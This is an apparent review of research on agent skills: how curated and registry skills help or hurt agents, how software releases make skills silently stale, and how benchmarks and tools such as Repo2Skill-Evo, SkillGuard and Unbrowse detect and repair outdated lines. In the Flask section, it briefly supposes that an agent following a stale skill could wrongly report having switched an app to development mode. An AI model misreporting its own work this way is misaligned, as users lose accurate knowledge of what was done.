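Only 2 of the 125 failures came from using a skill on a task it was not meant for. In nearly all the others, the skill was relevant, but the agent followed its defaults, examples or templates where the task called for something else. The spreadsheet skill and the Linkerd template were both clearly relevant to their tasks. An agent that matches a skill's description to a request does not learn whether the API version or output format in the skill suits the task.

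The figure of 2 in 125 shows that many failures remain after skills have been filtered for relevance, as they have been when an agent picks the best match from a registry. It cannot show that on-topic skills are more dangerous than off-topic ones, because most off-topic skills were excluded before the first run. The experiment used registry skills that resembled a curated skill for the task, and the agent could decline to load one that looked unsuitable.

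Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. For 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill, they ranked public skills by relevance and ran the curated skill and the five highest-ranked public ones. In 23% of cases, a lower-ranked candidate did better than the first choice. They then broke each task into basic operations and reordered the same candidates by how well they supported those operations, which raised the first choice's pass rate by a modest 4 to 6 points.

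Cheng and colleagues also found that the value of a skill depends on which agent uses it. They ran all 87 tasks with nine combinations of three models and three agent programs. On 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Chance will account for some of these reversals, but the run records also include agents struggling with a recommended procedure that they could neither carry out nor adapt. A good result with one model is therefore limited evidence that a skill will help another.

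### Following a skill too closely

Jiang, Huang and colleagues studied how agents use the skills they are given by comparing 528 sets of three runs on the same task: one with no help, one with a cleaned-up record of earlier attempts, and one with a skill made from those attempts. A language model classified what happened in each run. In 65.7% of the runs with a skill, the skill helped by giving the agent a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks. In only 4.5%, it supplied knowledge that the agent lacked.

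This seems to conflict with the SkillsBench results on SEC filings and flood risk, where the facts in the skill made a large difference. The results probably differ because people who knew the field wrote the SkillsBench skills, whereas Jiang, Huang and colleagues made theirs from agents' earlier attempts, which would rarely contain a standard or a web address that the agents could not find for themselves.

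Skills nearly eliminated some kinds of error. For example, failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without a skill to 0.2% of runs with one. But in 10.0% of runs with a skill, the agent misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically, overlooked a condition attached to it, or kept an assumption that no longer held.

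The classification is limited because its categories come from a sample of about 3% of the records and because all the tasks involve working with a command line and other tools. A human annotator who independently sorted the sample's labels into the same categories agreed with the model on 95.8% of them.

### How often skills do harm

A failure rate can't be calculated from Dong and colleagues' 307 cases. Dividing 307 by 20,664 gives 1.5%, but 20,664 counts every pair that the design allowed, and one bad skill can appear in many pairs. The researchers also added skills to the benchmarks to find more failures, then set aside the ambiguous ones. The breakdown by cause describes the failures they confirmed with one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in one agent program, OpenCode, and the mix might differ with another model.

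Benchmarks give a rough idea of how often skills cause harm, although each counts something different. In the first edition of SkillsBench, curated skills lowered the average pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks, or 19%. The largest drop was 39.3 percentage points, on a task about merging classification trees, and the next largest was 14.3. The later edition's audit of harmful cases lists drops of 1.9 to 7.4 points, or one to four runs out of 54. In these cases, Li and colleagues found that agents used a heavier method than the task needed, gave up a better approach of their own, or got stuck with a tool they could not debug. In SWE-Skills-Bench, 3 of 49 skills were harmful.

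All of these figures come from tests in containers whose software did not change between runs, and reviewers had checked the curated SkillsBench skills for errors beforehand. The rates therefore leave out most of the harm caused by facts that changed after a skill's author wrote them down.

Finding the cause of a failure is easier than predicting the failure. Dong and colleagues built SkillTriage, a tool in which a language model examines a confirmed pair of runs and identifies the cause. It chose the same detailed cause as the human reviewers in 111 of the 125 failures and 132 of the 182 cases of excess cost. But it needs a reference run that passed, and someone using a skill on a new job usually has only one run and no checking script to decide whether it passed.

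## Repository skills left out of date by a new release

Most software in daily use changes every few weeks or months, unlike the fixed versions in SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines how such changes affect skills and whether agents can repair them. The team, from ByteDance, Peking University and Beijing Jiaotong University, gave agents skills for one version of a program and a list of the changes in a later version. On a measure that rewards fixing outdated lines and penalizes needless edits, the best of six models scored 69.7% and the worst 29.9%.

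A software repository stores a project's source code, its documentation and a history of every change. Maintainers periodically publish a release, a fixed and numbered version for other people to install. A patch is a text file that lists the differences between two versions as lines removed and lines added. A repository skill records how to work with one project, for example which functions to call and which settings exist. An agent could read the source code for every task instead, but that takes many more tokens, and skills alone gave about the same quality when Duan and colleagues compared the two on ten repositories. In *Repo-To-Skill* (2026), an agent scored 14.0% higher on the PassNet benchmark with skills made from repositories than without them. The test used a fixed setup, so it doesn't show how the skills would perform after the next release.

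### Silent staleness

When maintainers publish a release, the skills people have already installed do not change, and agents keep finding and loading them. Duan and colleagues use the term "silent staleness" for skills that a release has made partly wrong, with no signal to show which part.

One example involves Flask, a Python framework for building web applications. A skill written for version 2.2.5 explains how to switch an application between development and production using the FLASK_ENV environment variable, the ENV configuration key, and the app.env property. According to Pallets' *Changes*, the official change log, version 2.3.0 removed all three. Developers now turn on debug mode, which helps them find errors, with a command-line option or an argument in the code.

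An agent that follows the old skill on Flask 2.3.0 will notice some of these changes and miss others. If its code reads app.env, Python raises an error. But an operating system accepts an environment variable with any name, so setting FLASK_ENV to "development" produces no error and has no effect. The agent could then wrongly report that it had switched the application to development mode.

The Flask case also shows why a date is not always enough. Dating the wage limit would have fixed the payroll skill, because everybody's limit changes on January 1. But Pallets released Flask 2.3.0 on April 25, 2023, and then released 2.2.5 on May 2 for people still using the older series. A skill written for 2.2.5 that day would be newer than 2.3.0, which contradicts it, but would still be correct on any computer running 2.2.5. To judge the skill, an agent has to know which version it describes and which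 version is installed. Duan and colleagues recommend that a skill carry the number of the release it came from.

The same problem affects people who write skills for their own use. The developer of skillrot, a program that searches skills for outdated commands, describes a case in notes copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms. A release of OpenAI's Codex changed its review command so that the option `--base` could no longer be combined with a written prompt. The developer's skill kept producing the old combination and "failed silently, mid-task". Skillrot's first version would not have caught this, because the command and the option both still exist. It finds options that have been removed or renamed, which the developer considers far more common. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *SkillAudit* that changes in tools often become visible only when somebody uses the skill.

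### Building the test

Duan and colleagues illustrate their procedure with HKUDS's *CLI-Anything*, which generates command-line programs that let agents operate ordinary applications, such as the drawing program Inkscape. The project changes quickly. HKUDS released version 0.2.0 on March 30, 2026, and its news page has entries for 14 of the first 18 days of April. On April 18 it announced that it was moving all its SKILL.md files into one folder, so any instruction that gave an old location would soon be wrong.

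For the step from version 0.2.0 to 0.3.0, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a set of skills from version 0.2.0 alone and logged the source file behind each claim. The description of how the Inkscape program loads a project, for instance, cites the file inkscape_cli.py.
2. A checking program looked up the files and names that each set cited, and rejected a set if too many of them did not exist.
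3. An expert chose the stronger set, corrected it against the source code of version 0.2.0, and froze it.
4. The researchers compared the frozen skills with the official patch to version 0.3.0, which changes how a documented data format behaves, and marked the lines that the patch proved wrong.
5. Each agent received the frozen skills and the patch, without the marks, and edited the skills.

The expert was necessary because the program in step 2 checks only that a file or function exists, and a skill can name a real function but contain wrong advice about it.

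In step 4, a script searched the patch for names, paths, commands and settings that appear in the skills. The researchers then read the skills alongside the patch, removed flagged lines that were still correct, and added stale lines the script had missed, such as a claim in ordinary prose. They checked every line in the final list by hand. For the Flask skill, the list includes rows of a reference table, written instructions and lines of a script, all made wrong by the same change.

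Agents also had to describe the software's new state directly, without recounting what had changed. A copy of the project's own Inkscape skill on Open Skill Index's *CLI-Anything* page shows why that matters. It says that if a user names a project file that doesn't exist, the program "now seeds a new in-memory document instead of failing immediately". "Now" has no date or version attached, so a reader with an older installation cannot tell whether the sentence applies.

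The finished benchmark covers 105 such steps between releases, called transitions, from 57 repositories. It has 1,158 skills, about 11 per transition, and 12,217 stale lines. Transitions range from 5 to 375 stale lines, with a median of 92. Version numbers are a poor guide to how many lines become stale. The step from 1.8.0 to 1.8.1 of a project named Warp, which looks like a minor fix, made 199 lines stale, while the step from 0.17.6 to 0.18.0 of DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, made only 9 stale.

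These counts can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary release makes a skill stale, because the benchmark includes only transitions that did. Duan and colleagues excluded the rest, and they favored active projects and releases that changed commands, settings or file layouts. Almost two-thirds of the transitions (65 of 105) come from software for building AI agents or for training and running models, a field that changes unusually fast.

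### Scoring an update

Let G be the set of stale lines in the researchers' list, and R the set of old lines that the agent deleted or reworded. Vertical bars around a set denote the number of lines in it, and G ∩ R is the set of lines in both G and R.

Recall = |G ∩ R| / |G|

Precision = |G ∩ R| / |R|

F1 = 2 |G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|)

Recall is the share of stale lines that the agent dealt with. Precision is the share of its changes that affected stale lines. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high.

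If a transition has the median 92 stale lines and an agent changes 100 lines, 70 of them stale, its recall is 70/92 (76%) and its precision is 70/100 (70%). Its F1 is 140/192 (73%), slightly better than the best model's average, but it has still left 22 stale lines in the skills and altered 30 lines that were right.

Either precision or recall alone would be misleading. If the skills in this example had 1,000 lines in total, an agent that rewrote every line would have a recall of 100% but an F1 of only 17%. An agent that fixed a single stale line and stopped would have a precision of 100% but an F1 of 2%.

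A stale line counts as dealt with once the agent has changed it, even if the new text is also wrong. At least 22 lines in the example are therefore still wrong. Precision falls even when the agent harmlessly rewords a correct line, so a low precision score can overstate the damage.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the updated skills. Each judge gave up to two points on each of five questions, such as whether the skills described the new release's functions correctly and whether they kept guidance that was still valid. No model averaged more than 1.38 out of 2 on correctness from either judge. Both judges were also among the models tested, but GPT-5.4 rated Claude Opus 4.6's updated skills above its own, 7.54 to 7.18 out of 10.

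Duan and colleagues did not have agents run new tasks with the updated skills, so it is unclear how much harm the leftover lines would do. A stale line about a rarely used option may never matter, but a stale version number like the one in the Linkerd template can contribute to a failure.

### Two ways to fail

Each model attempted every transition three times, for a total of 315 runs per model. All six models used the same simple agent program, which had general tools for running commands and for finding, reading and editing files. They had at most 50 turns, where a turn is choosing an action and seeing its result.

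| Model | Average F1 | Affected files the agent reached | Lines changed per stale line | Runs that used up all 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 95% | 1.01 | 1.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 95% | 1.01 | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 93% | 2.84 | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.0% | 74% | 0.60 | 47.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2 Pro | 39.8% | 53% | 0.42 | 14.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 29.9% | 51% | 0.30 | 68.6% |

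The three lowest-scoring models mostly failed by missing files that needed changes. MiniMax M2.5 reached about half of those files and changed nothing in 20% of its runs. The changes it made were well chosen, with a precision of 74.9%, so someone who checked only those would get a good impression of its work. But its recall was 22.6%, which would leave about 71 of the 92 stale lines in place on a median transition.

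GPT-5.4 edited too broadly. It had the highest recall of the six, 74.6%, but a precision of only 55.7%. Its mean of 2.84 changed lines for each stale line overstates how much it usually changed. An agent that changes 2.84 times as many lines as are stale cannot have a precision above 1/2.84, or 35%. GPT-5.4's average precision was well above that, so a minority of runs with very large rewrites must have raised the mean. The broad editing seems to have done some harm, because both judges gave GPT-5.4 the lowest marks of the six for keeping guidance that was still valid.

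Updates were better in runs where the agent reached every affected file, with an average F1 of 67.3%, compared with 41.0% for the rest. Part of the gap arises because stronger models find more files and edit them better. When the researchers removed the average differences between models and between transitions, the correlation between files reached and F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.48, which is still substantial.

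Taking the best of three attempts at each transition raises the score of Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.1% and that of MiniMax M2.5 to 46.0%. But the researchers used the list of stale lines to pick the best attempt. A developer without that list would not know which of the three updates to keep.

The tested models already have successors, which would probably score higher. The test conditions also held the agents back. GLM-5.1 came second even though the 50-turn limit cut off two-fifths of its runs, and a program designed for maintaining skills could have kept track of which files remained. Scores varied widely among models from the same period, which suggests that much of the difficulty is simply in being thorough, and later models may be better at that.

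### Telling the agents which files to fix

Duan and colleagues tested whether finding the files was the agents' only difficulty. They chose the 20 lowest-scoring transitions that had at least 20 stale lines, with no more than one from each repository. They then repeated the runs, adding only the paths of the skill files that contained stale lines to the instructions. The agents still had to work out which lines to change.

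Average F1 rose from 32.8% to 45.0%. All six models improved, and the weaker ones generally gained more. Doubao Seed 2 Pro, ByteDance's own model, rose from 16.9% to 37.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 53.6% to 62.3%. The researchers chose the hardest transitions by their scores in the original runs and used those same runs as the baseline, so new runs might have scored slightly higher even without the list. That effect is probably small, because each transition's score is an average of 18 runs.

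Even with the list, the agents dealt with only 45.3% of the stale lines on average. One likely reason is that a release can make a line wrong even if the line doesn't name what changed. A search for FLASK_ENV would find the instruction to set the variable but not a later step such as "confirm that the mode is now production", which makes sense only if the old setting still exists. The researchers counted such dependent lines as stale, and an agent can find them only by following the procedure step by step.

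Small changes are hard for a different reason. Almost everything in the skills is still right, so the agent has to find a few stale lines and leave the rest alone. The DeepSpeed transition, with its 9 stale lines, had the lowest average score of the listed examples, 5.9%. An agent that fixed all nine but also reworded 30 correct lines would have an F1 of 37.5%.

### Lines that an update misses

An agent that works from one patch at a time may never correct a line it missed. If it overlooks one use of FLASK_ENV while updating the Flask skill from 2.2.5 to 2.3.0, the patch for the next release won't include the variable, because Pallets has already removed it. If every release left 22 stale lines behind, as in the worked example, the skills would contain 110 wrong lines after five updates. The true number could be lower, because later edits may fix some by accident. To find the rest, somebody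 would have to compare the whole skill with the current source code.

An incomplete update can also make the skill look more reliable than it is. The file has a new date and perhaps a new version number, so a reader may assume it is current. But the agent that edited it may have missed some of the lines affected by the release or corrected them wrongly.

*From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of how people adopt and maintain skills, found that 53% of skills had no changes after somebody adopted them. Some of these skills may still be current, since a skill that records only its owner's preferences may need no changes for years. But a user can't assume that somebody has reviewed an adopted skill after each release of the software it describes.

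Some maintainers put skills in the same package as the software, so the people who make a change can also check the skill. The *CLI Reference* for the TanStack libraries describes a command that reports whether the skills in a package may need review. The command can also create reminders as part of a project's automated work on GitHub, but a person still makes the decision about each line. A system called SkillGuard instead checks whether the skill's assumptions hold in the environment where it will run, so it can catch a change even if nobody has compared the skill with the patch.

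## Checking a skill's assumptions against live services

SkillGuard does not wait for an agent to fail. Outdated lines often cause no error, the silent staleness that *Repo2Skill-Evo* measures, so a tool that repairs skills after a failure would never find them. SkillGuard reads the skill, picks out what it assumes about the outside world and tests those assumptions. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, presented it that May, working at Renmin University of China and KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. Three months earlier, Jiang and colleagues had written that proactive drift detection was "largely absent from current systems". (A security scanner that they mention is also named SkillGuard, but the two are unrelated.)

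Skill owners seldom check these assumptions by hand. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, followed 84,200 skills on GitHub and found that 58.5% had fewer than five changes after they were created. Of the gaps between changes, 83.1% were shorter than a week and 6.0% were longer than a month. Most owners seem to adjust a skill while it is new and then leave it alone, even though the software it depends on keeps changing.

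### Operational values and incidental mentions

An environment contract is a testable assumption about the outside world that must hold for a skill to work. For example, a package must still have a certain function, a web service must still answer at a certain address, or its response must still contain a certain field. Skill authors rarely label these assumptions, which appear in commands, sample files and ordinary sentences.

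The simplest way to check a skill's assumptions is to pull every web address, version number and setting out of the file and test each one. Software teams already run probes like this as part of continuous integration (CI), the automatic checks that run whenever somebody changes a project. Fan and colleagues object that a changed value matters only if the skill relies on it. For example, a version number in a pinned dependency, an instruction to install exactly that version, affects what the agent does, while the same number in a comment does not. They call values the skill relies on operational and the rest incidental.

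Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, met the same problem in building a program that lists what a skill depends on. The program counts any package that appears in an installation command. For a package named only in the text, it checks for an exact match in the package registry and also checks the surrounding sentences, to exclude packages from examples and troubleshooting notes.

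### From mention to repair

Suppose a skill contains these lines (they are invented, but the Flask change is the real one from version 2.3.0):

```
# Tried with Flask 2.2.5
pip install flask
export FLASK_ENV=development
flask run
```

SkillGuard first uses a pattern-matching program to find 15 families of text, such as web addresses, version constraints, environment variables and command-line options. A language model then reads the skill, adds assumptions that patterns would miss, such as the expected format of a response, and classifies each item by its role. The result is a list of contract records, typically 15 to 40 per skill.

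Each record has the form c = (t, r, v, e), where t is the type of assumption, r its role, v the value to check and e the evidence span, the piece of the skill that the value came from. For the lines above, the records would look roughly like this:

| Type | Role | Value | Evidence span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Incidental | 2.2.5 | `# Tried with Flask 2.2.5` |
| Dependency | Operational | flask | `pip install flask` |
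| Configuration | Operational | FLASK_ENV | `export FLASK_ENV=development` |

If the second line had been `pip install flask==2.2.5`, the version number would have been operational too.

SkillGuard then discards the incidental records and tests the rest. In one mode, it compares them with a supplied list of known changes, each with a type, an old value, a new value and a source. The Flask change would be (configuration change, FLASK_ENV, `--debug`, the official change log). SkillGuard reports a violation if the types are compatible and the record's value matches the old value. Two values match if they are identical, share a substring, or have two meaningful words in common, or just one if the types fit closely. FLASK_ENV matches exactly, so SkillGuard would flag the third line. The rule ignores the installed version, so it would also flag the line on a computer that still runs Flask 2.2.5,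 where the line works.

In the other mode, SkillGuard works without a supplied list and checks operational values against public evidence from package registries, the responses of web addresses and the conventions of a software ecosystem. It may miss a change in a value it cannot reliably check.

SkillGuard also uses the violation to guide the repair. The model that edits the skill receives the failed record, its evidence span, the old and new values if SkillGuard has them, and instructions for that type of change. It makes two attempts, and SkillGuard keeps the first that passes a text check. For a simple substitution, the check requires the file to contain the new value and not the old one.

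That check can pass a faulty skill or fail a correct one. A Flask skill that used `flask run --debug` would pass even if a later step still told the agent to confirm that the mode was "production". A correct skill that warned readers not to use `FLASK_ENV` would fail because the old name would still be in the file.

### DriftBench

To measure all this, Fan and colleagues built DriftBench, a set of 880 pairs. Each pair joins a skill to a change, or to an edit that should make no difference:

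| Kind of pair | Number |
|---|---|
| Constructed changes that break an assumption | 174 |
| Real changes that break an assumption | 107 |
| Controls: nothing changed | 49 |
| Controls: only the formatting changed | 300 |
| Controls: a value changed, but the skill does not rely on it | 250 |

The constructed changes start from the 49 skills in SWE-Skills-Bench. The language model Qwen3.6-Plus proposed six to eight for each skill, 422 in all. DeepSeek-R1, a model from another company, judged them, and the researchers settled disputes using registry records. Of the 422, 174 were kept. The real changes come from public registries and change logs, including those for Python and JavaScript packages. People also audited a random fifth of the benchmark. They corrected details in 14 of 176 pairs but changed no verdicts on whether a skill was out of date.

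The 599 controls test for false alarms. The last group is the hardest because a value does change. For example, a version number in a commentary changes, or a web address gets an alias that leads to the same place.

The benchmark covers the kinds of change that software registries record. A change in tax law, for example, would not appear in any of the registries the researchers searched. The real changes in the benchmark are also fairly easy to spot, since SkillGuard's text patterns alone found 78% of them, compared with 33% of the constructed ones.

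### False alarms and missed changes

SkillGuard raised no false alarm on any of the 599 controls. With that many cases, the true rate is probably below 0.6%. On known changes it was right every time it reported a violation, and with the best of five language models it found 76% of them. Here is how it compared with other methods:

| Method | Changes found | False alarms | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
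| Comparing text | 30% | 0% | Old and new text |
| Testing every value, whatever its role | 30% | 40% | Live access |
| Scanning declared dependencies | 11% | 10% | A version database |
| Extracting assumptions in one pass of a model | 45% | 0% | One model call |
| SkillGuard | 76% | 0% | Contracts and a list of changes |
| Running the whole skill | 100% | 0% | A complete working environment |

The last row comes from a simulation that assumes everything the skill needs is available, so it is an upper limit.

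The 40% and zero figures are not closely comparable. If CI-style tests had raised alarms on 40% of the 599 controls, they would have produced about 240 false alarms. At their reported precision of 60% (the share of alarms that were right), they would also have produced about 360 correct alarms, but DriftBench contains only 281 real or constructed changes. The 40% must therefore come from a different or smaller set of cases, or from a different way of counting. There is still reason to expect more false alarms from tests that ignore role, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

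The 76% is also based on few cases. With the best model, SkillGuard found 32 of the 42 changes listed in the breakdown by type. It found all eight changed web addresses and version numbers, but only 24 of the other 34 changes, which included changes to settings, data layouts and login methods. With the other four models, it found 62%, 57%, 54% and 24% of changes.

SkillGuard misses some changes because it never tests the values involved. In a separate audit of 200 mentions, it recognized 83.4% of the values that people had judged operational. It treated the rest as incidental, so its tests cannot catch a change in them.

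Fan and colleagues then scanned 49 real skills without a list of changes. They had recorded beforehand which skills were stale, so that SkillGuard's results could not influence their judgment. SkillGuard flagged 12 of the 22 stale skills and 2 of the 27 current ones, a precision of 86% (12 of 14).

On a second look, they decided that the two apparent false alarms were also real changes, but kept 86% as the main figure. That was sensible, because one of the two was a redirect on a documentation page for the data tool dbt, and they had already given documentation redirects as an example of a change that may be harmless.

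### Using the failure to guide the repair

When a model was told only that "the skill is stale", it produced an acceptable repair in 2 of 20 cases (10%). When it was given SkillGuard's failed contract records, it succeeded in 25 of 32 (78%), so knowing which line is wrong clearly helps. But a plain description of the change led to success in 12 of 20 cases (60%), and the difference between that and the contract records could be due to chance. Having a model criticize and revise its own work for three rounds succeeded in 16 of 20 cases (80%) but used nearly twice as many tokens.

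The 32 cases match the 32 changes SkillGuard had found. Counting the ten it missed, 25 of 42 changes, or 60%, ended with a repair that passed the text check. In a separate simulation of live monitoring, SkillGuard detected 8 of 11 stale skills and repaired 3 of them. None of the three login changes among the 42 got a successful repair, probably because a new login method usually needs different steps rather than a different value. The researchers recommend that people review repairs before using them, especially for logins and data layouts.

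### What a clean result is worth

SkillGuard's recall is 76%, so it gives no alert for about one change in four. A run with no alerts is therefore some evidence that a skill's assumptions still hold, but weaker evidence than "100% precision" might suggest, because precision measures only how many of the alerts are correct.

The payroll section estimated that a line has a 61% chance of still being right after a year, under its assumed rate of change. Suppose a check catches 76% of changes and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing wrong with that line, the chance rises to

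0.61 / (0.61 + 0.39 × 0.24) = 87%

If ten such lines change independently and all have clean results, the chance that every one is right is 0.87^10, or about 24%. Without a check it would be 0.7%, but the skill probably still contains a stale line. The weakest of the five models found 24% of changes, so a clean result from it would raise the chance that a single line is right only from 61% to 67%.

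These calculations use the recall from tests in which somebody supplied the list of changes. The live scan is closer to ordinary use, and its results were weaker. SkillGuard left 35 of the 49 skills unflagged, and 10 of those were stale. A clean result therefore lowered the chance that a skill was stale from 45% to 29%. That is a reasonable ground for checking the flagged skills first, but it doesn't justify reporting the other 35 as verified.

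Flagged skills can also contain more stale lines than the alert lists. The scan counted a skill as correctly flagged if SkillGuard found any confirmed problem in it, so fixing that problem does not mean the rest of the file is current.

### Scheduled tests of live endpoints

Another approach is to call the service itself at regular intervals. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Mac Gregor Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a system that does this. Many web pages fetch their data from addresses, called endpoints, that the site's owner never published for outsiders. Unbrowse records a browser's traffic, infers how these endpoints behave, and packages them as skills that other agents can call directly. At the time of the paper, it had about 10,000 endpoints from more than 500 sites.

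An Unbrowse skill consists almost entirely of embedded facts: an address, the parameters it accepts and the layout of the response. The site's owner can change any of these without telling anyone. So every six hours, a program on each user's computer calls the endpoints it can safely test and compares the responses with the recorded layout. If a field has disappeared or changed type, the program flags the endpoint for another check.

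A skill can then be in one of three states:

- Active skills appear in search and agents can run them.
- Deprecated skills have shown low reliability, so they stay in search but rank lower.
- Disabled skills have endpoints that have definitely failed, and they leave the search results until they pass a new check.

The short interval is the main advantage. If an endpoint changes about once a month, the chance that it has changed within three hours of a successful test is about 0.4%. But the program tests only GET requests, which normally fetch data without altering anything. It cannot test an endpoint that places an order or deletes a record, because the test would carry out that action.

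Age also lowers a skill's place in the search results, although not by much. Unbrowse calculates freshness as 1/(1 + d/30), where d is the number of days since the last update, so a skill last updated 30 days ago scores 0.5. Freshness makes up 15% of the total ranking score, and similarity between the request and the skill's text makes up 40%. A month without an update therefore lowers the total by 0.075 points out of 1, which a 0.19 higher similarity score would offset. An agent that takes the top result may get a skill whose text is more similar to the request instead of one updated more recently.

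Several parts of the system were unfinished when Tham and colleagues published the paper. The check before a skill was published looked only at the structure of its files and did not call the endpoints, although the design required at least half of them to work. The system counted consecutive failures but did not yet use the count to demote skills automatically, so somebody had to do it manually. Independent validators, who would lose money for vouching falsely, were also still only planned. Unbrowse (2026) reports in its June README that scores now take account of consecutive failures and changed layouts, and that new endpoints stay in a "shadow state" until somebody independently verifies them. The README does not mention automatic demotion.

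The paper's experiments measure speed and cost. On 94 sites, calling a stored endpoint took 950 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,404 for a browser. The experiments do not measure how many broken endpoints are caught by the tests run every six hours, so the paper has no figure comparable to SkillGuard's 76%.

Checks can also run just before an agent sees a skill. The system in *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) reads the live state of a service and withholds any skill that could not run at that moment. This avoids the gap between scheduled tests, but the checks need maintenance. A check's condition can stop matching the skill's, the check can read old data, or the service can change what a field means. Someone also has to decide whether to offer a skill when the service doesn't respond. A skill that passes may still be the wrong one for the request.

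When a fact has no endpoint to call, a person or an agent can compare the skill with official documentation on a schedule. *Skill Freshness Audit*, a skill on skills.sh, does this for skills about the Databricks data platform and related software. It adds to each skill's header the date of the last check and a rating of how quickly the contents change. It recommends monthly audits for fast-changing skills and quarterly audits for those that change at a moderate rate. A recent date doesn't guarantee that the skill is correct, because an auditor can overlook a line just as SkillGuard can.

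Regular checks cost money, and a skill's owners may decide they aren't worth it. One skill in Huang and colleagues' dataset looked for updates after every task until its developers removed the step to save time and tool calls.

### Facts and faults that these checks do not reach

Neither SkillGuard nor Unbrowse would have corrected the payroll skill. SkillGuard's live mode could test whether the Social Security Administration's page still loads, but the page loads even though the limit on it changes every year. Somebody would have to write a check that finds the right row of the table and compares it with step 2. Facts inside a company, such as what the finance team counts as revenue, are harder to check because there may be nothing online to compare the skill with.

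Registry and endpoint tests could help only a limited share of skills. Among 1.43 million public skills, Jia and colleagues found that 15.48% depend on software packages and 22.25% on external services, which is under 38% even if the two groups don't overlap. The rest can still contain deadlines, prices or legal rules. Checking skills one at a time can also miss dependencies that come from other skills. More than 70% of the Python and JavaScript packages that Jia and colleagues traced came in through another skill.

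Other problems exist only while the agent is working. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested skills that agents had learned for using websites on 355 tasks across three web systems, keeping each task the same but changing the conditions around it. Success rates fell, most sharply when pop-up windows blocked the agent's clicks. Testing the stored skill would not reveal this problem, since the site's pages and addresses could all still match the skill's description. Chen and colleagues therefore left the skills unchanged and had the agent choose its next action based on what the current page allows.

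The hardest errors to catch are wrong instructions that run without failing. The Linkerd template specifies the wrong protocol, HTTP/1, but a check against the current release would pass it because HTTP/1 is still a valid setting. Unbrowse's layout test would similarly miss a shop's price field switching from dollars to cents, because the field would keep its name and remain a number. An agent could then report a $20 item as costing $2,000.

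Running the whole skill would catch such errors only if the test included the right answer. Huang and colleagues found steps for checking results in only 35.2% of skills. Without such a check, a human reviewer who knows that the service uses gRPC or that the item costs $20 has to catch the error.

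## What agents do when the skill they read is wrong

Automatic checks and reviewers both miss errors, so an agent will sometimes load a skill that is wrong. It may then follow the error, or notice it and work around it. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind SkillGuard, measured how often each happens. Agents followed a known error and failed in 12% to 30% of runs, depending on the model.

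### Contradictions inside a skill

The errors in this study are contract inconsistencies. A contract inconsistency exists when two parts of a skill, or a skill and the environment it runs in, make incompatible claims about the same thing. (The "contract" here covers everything a skill's files commit to, whereas SkillGuard's contracts are single assumptions about the outside world.)

A skill called d3-visualization, for drawing charts with the JavaScript library D3, contradicts itself in three places. Its documentation gives D3's version as 6 in one place and lists 7.9.0 as the default in another. The documentation also tells agents to sort the data before drawing, so that the same data always produces the same chart, but the example script for bubble charts doesn't sort anything. For network diagrams, the documentation specifies fixed starting positions and a fixed number of steps, but the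 script sets neither. Reading the files is enough to find these contradictions, but not to tell whether any of them would spoil a chart.

Fan, Wang and colleagues audited 575 skills with a program that combines fixed rules and language-model checks, then reviewed its findings by hand and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies. At least one appeared in 67.4% of the 488 skills from GitHub and in 64.4% of the 87 from SkillsBench. The SkillsBench figure is surprisingly high, given that its reviewers had required skills to be free of errors. Among the GitHub skills, 85.8% of those with scripts or other extra files had an inconsistency, compared with 59.4% of those with only documentation.

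Few of these findings involve drift. Of the 1,022 inconsistencies in GitHub skills, 30 came from a change in an outside service and 18 from a change in a package's version. The program reads a skill's files without running the skill, so it probably missed many other changes of this kind.

### Repairing one error at a time

To test how the inconsistencies affect agents in practice, the researchers built WildSkills, a set of 49 tasks. Each task uses a GitHub skill with one confirmed inconsistency. An agent would most naturally use the faulty part of the skill to handle the user's request, and the input is large enough that doing the work without the skill would take more effort. A script checks the output and scores it by the share of checks it passes. The researchers also made a repaired copy of each skill, changing as little as they could and taking care not to give away the solution.

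Three models each attempted all 49 tasks three times with no skill, three times with the original skill and three times with the repaired one, for a total of 1,323 runs. Each of the 441 "executions" in the detailed analysis is a pair of runs, one with the original skill and one with the repaired skill. The last two columns below describe the run with the original skill, using the other run for comparison.

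| Model | Score, no skill | Score, original skill | Score, repaired skill | Gain from repair | Followed the error into failure | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 0.136 | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 0.085 | 24% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.023 | 12% | 56% |

An agent followed the error if the faulty behavior reached its output, so that a related check failed with the original skill and passed with the repaired one. It recovered if it ran into the error but still passed those checks. In most of the other pairs, the agent failed the related checks with both versions of the skill or never used the faulty part.

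Even the flawed skills raised scores by 0.18 to 0.21 compared with no skill. Repairing them helped on average, but the repaired skill scored lower than the original on 9 of the 49 tasks for Haiku, 14 for Qwen and 6 for DeepSeek. Chance probably explains some of those drops. A small correction can also lead an agent to take a different approach that works less well.

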